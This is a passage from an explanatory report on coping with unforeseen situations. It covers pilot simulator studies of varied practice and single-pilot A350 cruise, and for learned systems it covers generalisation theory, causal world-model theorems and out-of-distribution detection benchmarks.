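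Both groups of ten practised 14 runs with an engine or rudder failure, for about 30 minutes in total. Pilots in the predictable group knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each problem several times before moving on. Pilots in the varied group heard only that something would fail, and they got an explanation after the first run of each pair. Their failures alternated in type, and the side, timing and wind changed from run to run.

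In the main test, the right engine lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. Pilots had practised both kinds of failure, but never together, and had not practised landing with them. Slowing down to land would weaken the controls, and adding power from the good engine would make the roll worse. A pilot could land fast or descend steeply with little power, and could also reduce the good engine's thrust to match the weak one's.

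| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final part of the flight with helpful uneven throttle | 46% | 18% |
| Correctly called out the rudder failure | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

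If the kind of practice made no difference, the 11 successful landings would be split at least this unevenly in only about 1 in 180 experiments. Three pilots in the predictable group added power as they lost control of the roll, which is a natural way to regain speed but made this problem worse.

More pilots in the predictable group named the rudder failure (last row of the table), yet far fewer landed. Some of the pilots who didn't name the fault may have understood it but been too busy to say so. Even so, naming a fault is a different skill from managing its consequences. The varied group did say that the events were easier to understand, and their use of the throttle suggests that they understood how speed, thrust and control were related.

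The experiment cannot rule out recognition, although this looks like causal reasoning. All the pilots had felt the aircraft roll under uneven thrust during practice, and the varied group had felt it under more conditions, so that group may have had a wider range of remembered cases to match against. Widening a learned system's training distribution has a similar benefit. People seem to need far fewer examples, however. Seven hard-to-predict pairs of runs were enough here, although the pilots already had thousands of hours in other aircraft.

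The researchers also tested a problem unrelated to uneven thrust. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to drift from the true speed by one knot every second. Pilots could discover this by comparing the indicated speed with the aircraft's angle, its rate of climb or its speed over the ground. Nearly all of them did, but the varied group took 118 seconds on average and the predictable group took 136. By then, the indicator would have been wrong by more than 100 knots.

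The 18-second gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Varied practice helped pilots with a new combination of problems they had practised, but there is no good evidence that it made them better at dealing with surprise in general. A larger experiment might find a modest general benefit. It would need to test the pilots again after some months, because the Delft pilots took their test shortly after practising.

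### One pilot at the controls of an A350

Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. EASA commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. Dutch and German aerospace researchers ran one of the experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine two-pilot crews handled two long flights.

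On each flight the captain left for a simulated rest and the other pilot took over alone. If that pilot called for help, the captain came back within minutes but could only observe until 15 minutes after the call, to simulate sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. Most captains couldn't wait that long. In the failure scenario, six of the nine began to help early.

The first flight, from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, involved a sick passenger. The cabin crew reported dizziness, then unconsciousness, then an improvement and finally an emergency that required a quick landing. Meanwhile Lisbon, the obvious place to land, closed because of wind. Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second report, and the other five waited for the fourth. Those who called early generally had less to do alone. The others had reason to wait, because a false alarm would interrupt the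 captain's sleep and could disrupt the rest of the flight.

On the second flight, from Munich to San Francisco, a hydraulic system overheated ten minutes after the captain left, and the lone pilot had to switch it off. When the captain sat down again, a second system lost fluid, so the flight controls depended on the aircraft's electrical backup. The autopilot kept working throughout.

All nine lone pilots called the captain and switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another warning came on. He blamed his workload. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating for mental demand was 7.9 while the pilots were alone and 6.8 once they had the captain's help. Individual ratings varied widely, from 0 to 10 for the same failures.

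Four crews then headed for Iceland to land, and the other five turned back towards Britain or Ireland. Three crews calculated their landing distance without thrust reversers, the devices that redirect engine thrust forward to slow the aircraft. The reversers still worked, but excluding them from the calculation ruled out every nearby runway. That left only London, about an hour further away, even though the aircraft's instructions were to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't establish whether these crews wanted a safety margin or had forgotten the reversers.

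Across the 18 flights, eight lone pilots chose an airport before the captain was back on duty. Four of those choices later changed, some because the crew found a longer runway or better weather. Only one of the four was plainly a mistake. The pilot chose Lisbon after missing the notice that it had closed, and discovered the error when he explained his plan to the captain. A second pilot can also introduce an error. In another crew, the captain was the first to propose Lisbon, after missing the same notice.

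Some lone pilots put off the decision until the captain could take part. One crew kept flying towards Iceland while they waited, getting further from the British airports. Several pilots said afterwards that two people on duty would have decided sooner.

Their self-ratings are less informative. After the hydraulic failures, captains who had just returned rated their awareness of the situation at a median of 46.9, compared with 32.8 for the pilots who had been handling the failures. The score goes down when a person finds the situation demanding, so someone who has only watched for a few minutes can easily score higher than someone doing the work.

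The trials hardly tested unanticipated situations. The crews knew that something would interrupt each rest period, and the aircraft's central monitor diagnosed both hydraulic failures and displayed the steps to take. One pilot said that losing the second system "was not a big surprise". Several crews suggested that vaguer failures would be harder to diagnose. The trials also had no comparison flights with both pilots on duty from the start, so they can't measure how much worse one pilot does than two. Rutten and colleagues say that nine crews are too few to draw conclusions about probability.

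### Why equal safety could not be shown

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines these trials with a survey of pilots, earlier research and a separate experiment on sleep. It is the basis for EASA's conclusion that equal safety cannot yet be shown, which is a weaker claim than saying solo cruise is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the new systems meant to support the lone pilot, so some of the most important evidence was missing.

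EASA lists five main problems. Most would remain even if nothing unforeseen ever happened on a flight.

| Problem | Evidence | Connection with unforeseen events |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting incapacitation | In an earlier study, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle simulated incapacitation; no available instrument detects every kind | None needed; the pilot may simply fall ill |
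| Fatigue and drowsiness | 80% of crews in the sleep experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period | Indirect; a tired pilot may notice less |
| Sleep inertia | It can last up to 35 minutes after waking | Indirect; it delays help in any emergency |
| Physical needs | People go a little over two hours between toilet visits, and solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes | None |
| Lost cross-checking | Automation may check some predictable tasks, but not every decision | Direct when the task is one that no designer predicted |

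Pilot incapacitation alone is a strong argument for a second pilot. In American accident data from 1980 to 1989, 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft.

The sleep experiment gave a more encouraging result for solo cruise. Crews responded to an engine fire about equally well whether or not one pilot had just come back from rest. But that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test didn't show what would have happened if the fire had woken him.

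Rutten and colleagues examined detailed scenarios that include unforeseen events. They name volcanic ash among the conditions that can be hard to detect and hard to judge for severity. They also discuss false satellite-navigation signals, which can give a wrong position without setting off any warning. In such cases, noticing the problem depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. A lone pilot has nobody to question his explanation, and a surprise may interrupt whatever he was doing. These are plausible reasons to want two pilots, but they rest more on analysis than on the A350 results.

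EASA now plans to develop better cockpit technology and prove it on flights with two pilots before it considers smaller crews. Its research compared ways of using human crews and did not test pilots against an AI system.

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, look further ahead, to airliners with one pilot from take-off to landing. Because that pilot could become incapacitated at any moment, the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land by itself. The pilot would contribute only by making decisions in unforeseen situations. Rutten and colleagues argue that current automation cannot match a trained person's judgement in such situations, but this is expert opinion that the project didn't test.

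The pilot would have to make those decisions after hours of monitoring, and Rutten and colleagues note that the effects of a sudden rise in workload are poorly understood. The Delft experiment gives reason for caution about how well pilots would do, because only two of the ten pilots with predictable practice landed on the runway, even though the test aircraft could still be landed. People can adapt, and half an hour of better practice made a large difference, but the pilots who got it had just practised the principle they needed. An airline that kept a pilot on board for unforeseen events would have to guess which principles those events would involve.

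## What theory allows a learned system to do without relevant data

The Delft pilots with varied practice seem to have learned a principle about thrust, speed and control that still applied to a combination of failures they had never flown. When a situation is missing from its data, a learned system likewise depends on something besides its examples.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a program has to learn how a force depends on speed v, and its developers have measured the force at v = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. The true rule is v², as for the force on a control surface held at a fixed angle, so the measurements run 0, 1, 4 and so on up to 100. The rule v² fits all eleven exactly, but so does this one:

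v² − c × v × (v − 1) × (v − 2) × … × (v − 10)

At every measured speed one of the factors is zero, so the extra term is zero whatever the constant c is. At v = 20, however, the product of the factors is about 6.7 trillion, so the rule gives a force of 400 if c = 0 and a force of zero if c is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Between v = 0 and v = 10 these two versions of the rule differ by at most 0.00003, so more measurements in that range would hardly help to tell them apart.

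Most people would choose v² because it is simpler and because they know something about air. Neither reason comes from the measurements. The training loss is practically the same for both rules, so a learning method's choice depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the method. These include the network's form, its starting parameters and how the computer adjusts them. Every learning method has an inductive bias, and the quality of its answers beyond the data depends on how well that bias fits the problem.

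### No free lunch

Suppose a cockpit has three warning lights, each on or off, and the training data give the right decision, land or continue, for six of the eight combinations. Four rules fit all six examples, because either decision could be right for each of the two remaining combinations. Whatever a program predicts for those two, it is right about both under one rule, right about one under two rules, and wrong about both under the fourth. If the four rules are equally probable, the program gets one of the two right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

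The same count works for any number of inputs, and it is the core of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert made well known in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which every possible labelling of the inputs is equally probable. People often cite the theorem as proof that no general-purpose learning method can exist.

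The usual reply is that the world is not arbitrary, so some rules are more probable than others. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given sequence, makes this precise. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Treating all labellings as equally probable therefore means assuming that almost every rule looks like noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simple rules is enough for learning when the right answers follow a simple pattern, and that the no free lunch theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice.

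This is a good reply to the claim that general learning is impossible, but it is less reassuring about exceptions. The rules "clear radar means no dangerous cloud" and "clear radar means no dangerous cloud, unless there is volcanic ash" both fit any set of flights that never encountered ash. A learner that preferred simple rules would choose the first because it is shorter, and would be wrong about Flight 009. Simplicity also depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure it, and no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

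### A bound on error after a shift

If the new situations resemble the old ones to some degree, theory can limit how badly a system will do. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It concerns classifiers, programs that answer yes or no:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

- **Source error** is the share of wrong answers the trained classifier gives on the distribution its examples came from.
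- **Target error** is the share it gives on the new distribution.
- **Divergence** measures how differently the two distributions could treat the rules that the learning method is able to produce. Take two such rules and find how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules can show, so it lies between 0 and 2.
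- **λ** (lambda) is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule of that kind can achieve.

The proof compares the trained classifier, h, with the rule that achieves λ, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

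Suppose a classifier that decides whether a picture contains a runway is wrong about 2% of daytime pictures, and an airline wants to use it at dusk. The pair of rules with the largest gap disagrees on 10% of daytime pictures and 40% of dusk pictures. The gap is 0.30, and the divergence is twice that, 0.60. If some single rule has a combined error of 1% on daytime and dusk pictures, the bound is 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.33, so the classifier will be wrong about at most 33% of dusk pictures.

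When the divergence is at its maximum of 2, half of it is already 1, so the bound allows the classifier to be wrong every time and gives no information. This is probably the normal case for a large network and a truly new kind of input. A flexible method can usually produce two rules that agree on every daytime picture and disagree on every night picture, much like the two force rules that agreed up to v = 10 but gave 400 and 0 at v = 20.

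The bound is an upper limit on the error of any classifier the learning method might have learned, so a particular classifier may work well even when the bound is too high to guarantee it. For example, one that happened to rely on the runway's outline could work well at night.

The bound also requires information that may not exist. Developers can estimate the divergence from pictures without answers, but they need pictures from both distributions, and they have none of an event nobody has encountered. To find λ, they also need the right answers. A low divergence can even mislead them. If a pure concept shift reverses every right answer, the divergence is zero because the inputs look the same, but every rule that was right before the shift is wrong after it, so λ is 1.

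More of the old kind of data would not solve this. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) divides a related bound on error into the best achievable error, the error from learning from a limited sample, the change in the right answers and the change in the inputs. Only the sampling error shrinks as the training set grows, in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. A hundred times as many daytime pictures would cut it to a tenth and leave the other three parts unchanged.

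### How a network continues beyond its data

One can roughly predict what a common type of network will answer beyond its data. This type uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. As speed increases, each unit's output follows a straight line with one bend. A network with one layer of these units adds many bent lines together, so it can approximate the curve v² between 0 and 10 with short straight pieces. Beyond the last bend, the network's output continues in a straight line.

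Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that the outputs of ordinary networks of this type quickly settle into straight lines in every direction away from the origin, so the networks get most curved relationships wrong outside their training data. Their proof uses an approximation for very large networks, but their experiments with several training settings agreed with the result.

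Suppose a network has learned v² accurately up to v = 10. The slope of v² at that point is 20, so if the network continues in a straight line, its output for larger v is 100 + 20 × (v − 10).

| Speed v | True value | Straight continuation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 12 | 144 | 140 | 3% |
| 15 | 225 | 200 | 11% |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 25% |
| 30 | 900 | 500 | 44% |

A real network's final slope would differ a little from 20, but the pattern would be similar. If the numbers stood for the force on a control surface, a controller at v = 20 would predict three quarters of the true force. To produce a given force, it would move the surface a third too far. The error is small just outside the training range, which is one reason a system can seem to extrapolate well in tests that go only slightly beyond its data.

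A network whose units level off for large inputs fails differently, because its output eventually becomes flat. Networks of different designs can therefore make quite different predictions at v = 20 from the same eleven measurements. If developers give a ReLU network v² as its input instead of v, the correct relation is a straight line, and the network's tendency to extrapolate linearly becomes an advantage. Physical constraints can similarly supply an inductive bias. Xu and colleagues also identified conditions under which graph neural networks, which are organised around relations between objects, extrapolate well.

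A new situation can be a new combination of familiar faults, as in the Delft pilots' final test, without lying far outside the data in any one direction. The result about straight lines does little to help predict what a network would do in such a case.

### Estimating the chance of events that have not happened

Statistics can put an upper limit on the rate of events that are missing from a record, but only under assumptions that unanticipated events often violate. Suppose every flight has the same probability p of failure, independent of the other flights. The probability of n flights without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The **rule of three** is to use 3/n as the upper limit for the failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 flights without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000. For the nine ash encounters that ended without a crash, it is 33%, compared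 with the exact 28%, because the approximation is rough when n is small.

Very low failure rates take a lot of flying to demonstrate. If a regulator wanted evidence of less than one failure in a billion flight hours, the developers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

The limit also assumes that flights are independent and that p stays constant. Ten thousand flights over one desert in one summer are not ten thousand independent tests of the weather, and a software update may change p, so earlier flights no longer count in the same way. But the main problem for unanticipated events is that the limit applies only to the mix of flights in the record. Suppose one flight in a million meets ash, and the system always fails when it does. The probability that 10,000 flights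 include no ash is still 99%, so one would expect a clean record even from a system that cannot survive ash.

The **Good–Turing estimate** approximates the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If an airline has logged 10,000 unusual events and 150 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 150/10,000, or 1.5%.

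We can see why this works by removing each event from the log in turn and checking whether the other 9,999 include one of the same kind. Only the 150 events that are alone in their category have no match, so 1.5% of the events would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

This estimate assumes that events are independent and that their probabilities stay the same. A new type of engine or a newly active volcano could raise the true figure at once, but the change would take time to appear in the log. The estimate also depends on how people sort events into kinds. An airline that files everything under "engine trouble" will have few categories with a single event, and so a low estimate. If no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, even though new kinds are still possible. Nor can an airline tell from the 1.5% what the new events will be or how dangerous. It might decide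 to prepare for surprises in general, but it would have had no reason to prepare for ash in particular.

### Robustness and causal models

A system could handle a particular shift without examples of it if it knew how the relevant parts of the world affect each other. It was an open question whether robustness requires such knowledge or whether some other inductive bias would be enough. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) answered it for a certain class of problems.

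They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, made up of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The arrows matter when someone intervenes, that is, sets a variable from outside. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm. Without further assumptions, we cannot learn from records of needles and storms whether the storm's low pressure moves the needle or the needle brings the storm. We could find out by pushing the needle down by hand, because no storm would follow.

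Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. They treat distribution shifts as interventions that fix a variable, move its value by a constant or change it by some other set rule. They also include mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random.

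They proved that if an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, an observer can reconstruct the causal network, including every variable that affects the score, from the agent's decisions alone. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstructed network is approximate. It may lack some weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can compute good decisions for every such shift.

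A simplified case shows how the reconstruction works. An agent decides whether to close an airport after an eruption. If ash arrives, closing is better by 10 points, and if it doesn't, staying open is better by 2. The observer wants to know p, the agent's implied probability that an eruption brings ash to the airport. He tells the agent that with probability q there will be an eruption, and that otherwise something will keep ash away. The expected advantage of closing is then

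q × (10p − 2(1 − p)) − 2(1 − q) = 12pq − 2

An agent without regret switches from staying open to closing when this equals zero, which happens at q = 1/(6p). If the observer gradually raises q and sees the agent switch at one third, p must be one half. The observer can then repeat the procedure for a world without an eruption. If the two probabilities differ, the eruption affects the ash. The observer can work out the rest of the network by asking more questions of this sort.

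The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe.
- Someone tells the agent which shift has occurred, and it adapts without further training.
- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the world that affect its score. Closing an airport meets this condition because it does not move the ash, but flying an aircraft does not.
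- The best decision depends on the state of the world, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on the expected score although it affects the outcome.

Being told about the shift removes most of the difficulty in an unanticipated situation. Richens and Everitt reply that unannounced shifts are harder, so an agent needs at least as much causal knowledge to handle them. This is correct, but it shows only that causal knowledge is necessary for unannounced shifts, not that it is sufficient. A causal model is enough for good decisions once someone has identified the shift, but no one told the crew of Flight 009 that they were in ash. The theorem covers how to act after a shift has been identified, not how to notice or diagnose it.

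The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes a similar criticism and also objects to the term "world model". An observer can reconstruct a causal network from the agent's behaviour, but this does not show that the agent contains a separate representation of the world that it consults when making decisions.

Richens and Everitt do not claim that training will produce a causal model, and passive data may not contain enough information to learn one. In flights with healthy sensors, the measured angle between the wing and the air matches the true angle, so a learner can't tell which of the two should control the nose. The sensor fault in the Lion Air crash was in effect an intervention that changed the reading but not the true angle. A controller that coped with every such fault would have to treat the reading as an effect of the true angle, which it could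 not learn from records of normal flights alone.

### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and handles tools. This removed one of the more restrictive conditions, since most machines that need to cope with surprises also act on the world.

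Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied an agent that faces new goals in a fixed environment. They considered goals made of up to n steps, and assumed that the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices, an observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

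√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for an outcome with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.105, so the estimate is reasonably good. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the limit is about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. The result therefore does not require the agent to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand outcome from an impossible one. The limit would fall to 0.001 only if the agent were equally reliable on goals of more than 2,200 steps. Richens and colleagues accept that such agents need not learn rare transitions, and argue that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

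The method was tested on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, although a good average can hide large errors about rare events.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) does the same and requires only low average regret over a set of tests. But if one test in 10,000 involves ash and the agent fails it completely, its average regret rises by only 0.0001. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must represent differences its goals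 never test.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do not know which environment they are in and have to infer it from experience. If two environments lead to the same observed state but call for different actions there, an agent that does well in both must have different memory contents when it reaches that state. Yamin and colleagues also calculated how much the contents must differ. For example, they must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the agent always reaches the state, the wrong action loses 10 points, the agent falls at most 1 point short of the best possible total, and later rewards count almost as much as early ones.

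For an aircraft, the shared state could be a set of engine readings, and the memory could be of a glow or a smell a few minutes earlier. When the glow returned, Moody relied on such a memory in deciding to descend. Under the theorem, a successful agent would have to remember such clues only if ash were one of the environments in which it already did well.

### Shifts outside the assumed variables

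These theorems assume a fixed set of variables, environments or tests. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that their result does not cover shifts that change the set of variables, so it excludes a cause that is missing from the set. It does cover many shifts within the set, because mixtures of interventions can produce any combination of values at any frequency. For example, a known hazard could become a thousand times more common, or known faults could occur in a new combination.

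Including every variable in the world, ash among them, does not avoid this problem, because the theorem then applies only to agents that already do well when ash appears. We want to know whether a given system is such an agent, and good performance under every shift anyone has tested does not show that it is.

An agent that keeps a probability for each possible shift doesn't need to be told which one has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops a method in which the agent plans with joint probabilities for the state of the world and the shift. As evidence arrives, the agent raises the probability of shifts that made the evidence likely and lowers the others. But each update multiplies the old probability by a number, so a shift that starts at zero stays at zero. The hypothetical engine monitor of 1982 would still divide all the probability between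 its two categories, however strange the symptoms became.

Designers can add a category for "something else", and the Good–Turing estimate might suggest a starting probability for it. But they can't say what evidence an unspecified cause would produce, so the monitor has no principled way to update that probability. It also can't compute which action suits such a cause, but it could still choose a response that is tolerable under many causes, such as reducing power and leaving the area.

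The choice of variables also affects which situations count as new. Few people in 1982 would have listed "ash stops all four engines" as a possible event, but engineers knew about rock particles, melting points, combustor temperatures and gas flow past turbine vanes. A causal model built from those variables could in principle have predicted the failure without any record of such an event, although it would also have needed some evidence of ash in the air.

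## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

An engine monitor with a category for "something else" still needs a way to tell when that category applies. The usual approach is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which a program scores how unfamiliar each input looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using familiar data because they have no recordings of the events they most want to catch. For example, they may set it so that 5% of familiar inputs trigger the alarm.

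### Five kinds of score

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each category, and a formula called softmax turns these into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in category k = exp(z_k) / (sum over all categories j of exp(z_j))

The detector raises an alarm when the highest confidence is low. Softmax calculates the confidences by dividing 100% between the categories, even when none applies. Suppose the hypothetical engine monitor of 1982 has two categories, mechanical damage and fuel trouble, and gives a familiar fault raw scores of 10 and 5. Its confidence in mechanical damage is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. An engine full of ash might get raw scores of 3 and −2. The difference is still 5, so the confidence is still 99.3% and the detector raises no alarm.

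An energy score keeps the information that softmax discards, which is how large the raw scores are overall:

energy = −log(sum over all categories j of exp(z_j))

The energy is about −10 for the familiar fault and −3 for the ash, so a threshold of −6 would separate them. This works only if familiar inputs get higher raw scores, which training tends to cause but does not guarantee.

A third method measures distance. Inside a network, the input becomes a list of intermediate numbers called features, and developers can check how far a new input's features lie from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how features normally vary together. Suppose the features are simply the readings of two airspeed indicators. In the training data, their average m is usually about 300 knots, with a standard deviation of 30, and their difference d is usually about zero,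 with a standard deviation of 2. The distance is then

√( ((m − 300)/30)² + (d/2)² )

On Flight 009 the indicators showed 320 and 270 knots. Either reading would be ordinary alone, but together they give a mean of m = 295, a difference of d = 50 and a distance of about 25. Nearly all familiar pairs would have a distance below 3. An engineer could have written a rule to compare the two indicators, but the distance can also flag unusual combinations that no engineer thought to compare, as long as the features record them.

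Another option is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same examples from different random starting parameters, and use their disagreement as the score. The networks should agree where the data tightly constrain the answer and may disagree elsewhere. But networks of the same design share an inductive bias, so they can also make the same error. For example, five ReLU networks trained on the force rule v² might all underestimate the force at v = 20 by about the same amount.

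Finally, a network can learn to compress familiar inputs into a few numbers and then rebuild the inputs from those numbers. It should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. A monitor that predicts the next second's engine temperatures can use its prediction error in the same way. But some networks also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, and ordinary turbulence can be hard to predict.

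None of these methods can score something that no sensor records, such as the smell on Flight 009. One of the ten experts on aviation safety or AI interviewed for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) raised this problem about emergencies in general.

### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence almost always rises as inputs become more extreme, though one might expect it to fall.

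This happens for the same reason that these networks extrapolate in straight lines. If we multiply an input by a growing number t, each raw score eventually changes at a constant rate. The rates for different categories almost always differ, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. With two categories and a gap of 0.5 × t, the confidence is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. An energy score has the same weakness if the highest raw score keeps rising, because the input then looks more and more familiar.

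Confidence can't grow without limit for pictures, since pixels have a maximum brightness, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. Hein and colleagues also proposed a remedy for pictures, in which the computer searches during training around points outside the data for the input that gets the highest confidence, then adjusts the network to lower that confidence. This greatly reduced confidence far from the data without making the classifier noticeably worse at its original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra category to the network and proves that this category dominates the original ones far from the data.

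In these proofs, "far" means numerically extreme. A nighttime image of an ash cloud has ordinary pixel values, so a network could satisfy the guarantees and still give a wrong answer about it with high confidence.

### Whether detection can be learned at all

Most detectors are trained only on familiar examples, which limits what they can learn. Suppose one normal flight in 100 passes through thin haze. The best detector ignores haze if ash never looks like it, but raising an alarm may be better if ash usually does. The records of normal flights are identical in both cases, so no number of them is enough to determine which detector to choose.

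Fang, Li and Liu (2024) developed a general theory of such problems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, continuing work first published in 2022. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough data, can perform as close as one likes to the best available detector. They found a condition that every learnable case must meet, and proved that in several settings no method can succeed. They add that some of the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice. In the haze example, the difficulty disappears if developers know that ash never looks like anything in the normal records.

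Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. In practice, though, developers who don't know which case they face may not know when they have enough data.

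### Results on near and far pictures

Researchers usually test detectors on pictures, checking whether the detector can separate one collection, treated as familiar, from others. Collections that resemble the familiar one are called "near", and those that differ more are called "far". For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the split is based on how hard the pictures are to detect, not strictly on how similar their subjects are, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Near pictures are therefore harder to detect for ImageNet partly by definition.

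The two standard measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. For FPR95, testers set the threshold so that the detector correctly classifies 95% of one group (in most papers, the familiar pictures) and report the share of the other group it misclassifies.

The results below come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). Its detector uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to compare each picture with the names of familiar categories and with texts about other things.

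| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Kind | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, 100 other categories) | Near | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Far | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Far | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (hand-picked difficult pictures) | Near | 84.2% | 60.9% |
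| ImageNet | Textures (surfaces and patterns) | Far | 96.7% | 18.2% |

The CIFAR rows give a rough idea of how much detection depends on whether new pictures differ in appearance or just in subject. Both CIFAR collections consist of tiny photographs from the same source, so they look alike and differ mainly in what they show. Handwritten digits differ in both appearance and subject. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the detector made almost no errors on digits but failed on 60% of the pictures from the other CIFAR collection.

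Appearance can also change while the meaning stays the same, as with the runway at night. A detector that reacted to the darkness would raise an alarm even if the runway finder still worked. The near and far scores don't measure such false alarms.

Results also vary widely between tests. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examines zero-shot detectors, which need only the names of the familiar categories and no training pictures of them. In one test with Textures as the unfamiliar pictures, FPR95 was 32% using CLIP and 94% using a similar model called SigLIP2. With photographs of plants and animals, SigLIP2 could do better, at 3% compared with CLIP's 6%. A third model's FPR95 on NINCO ranged from under 2% to almost 99%, depending on which pictures counted as familiar.

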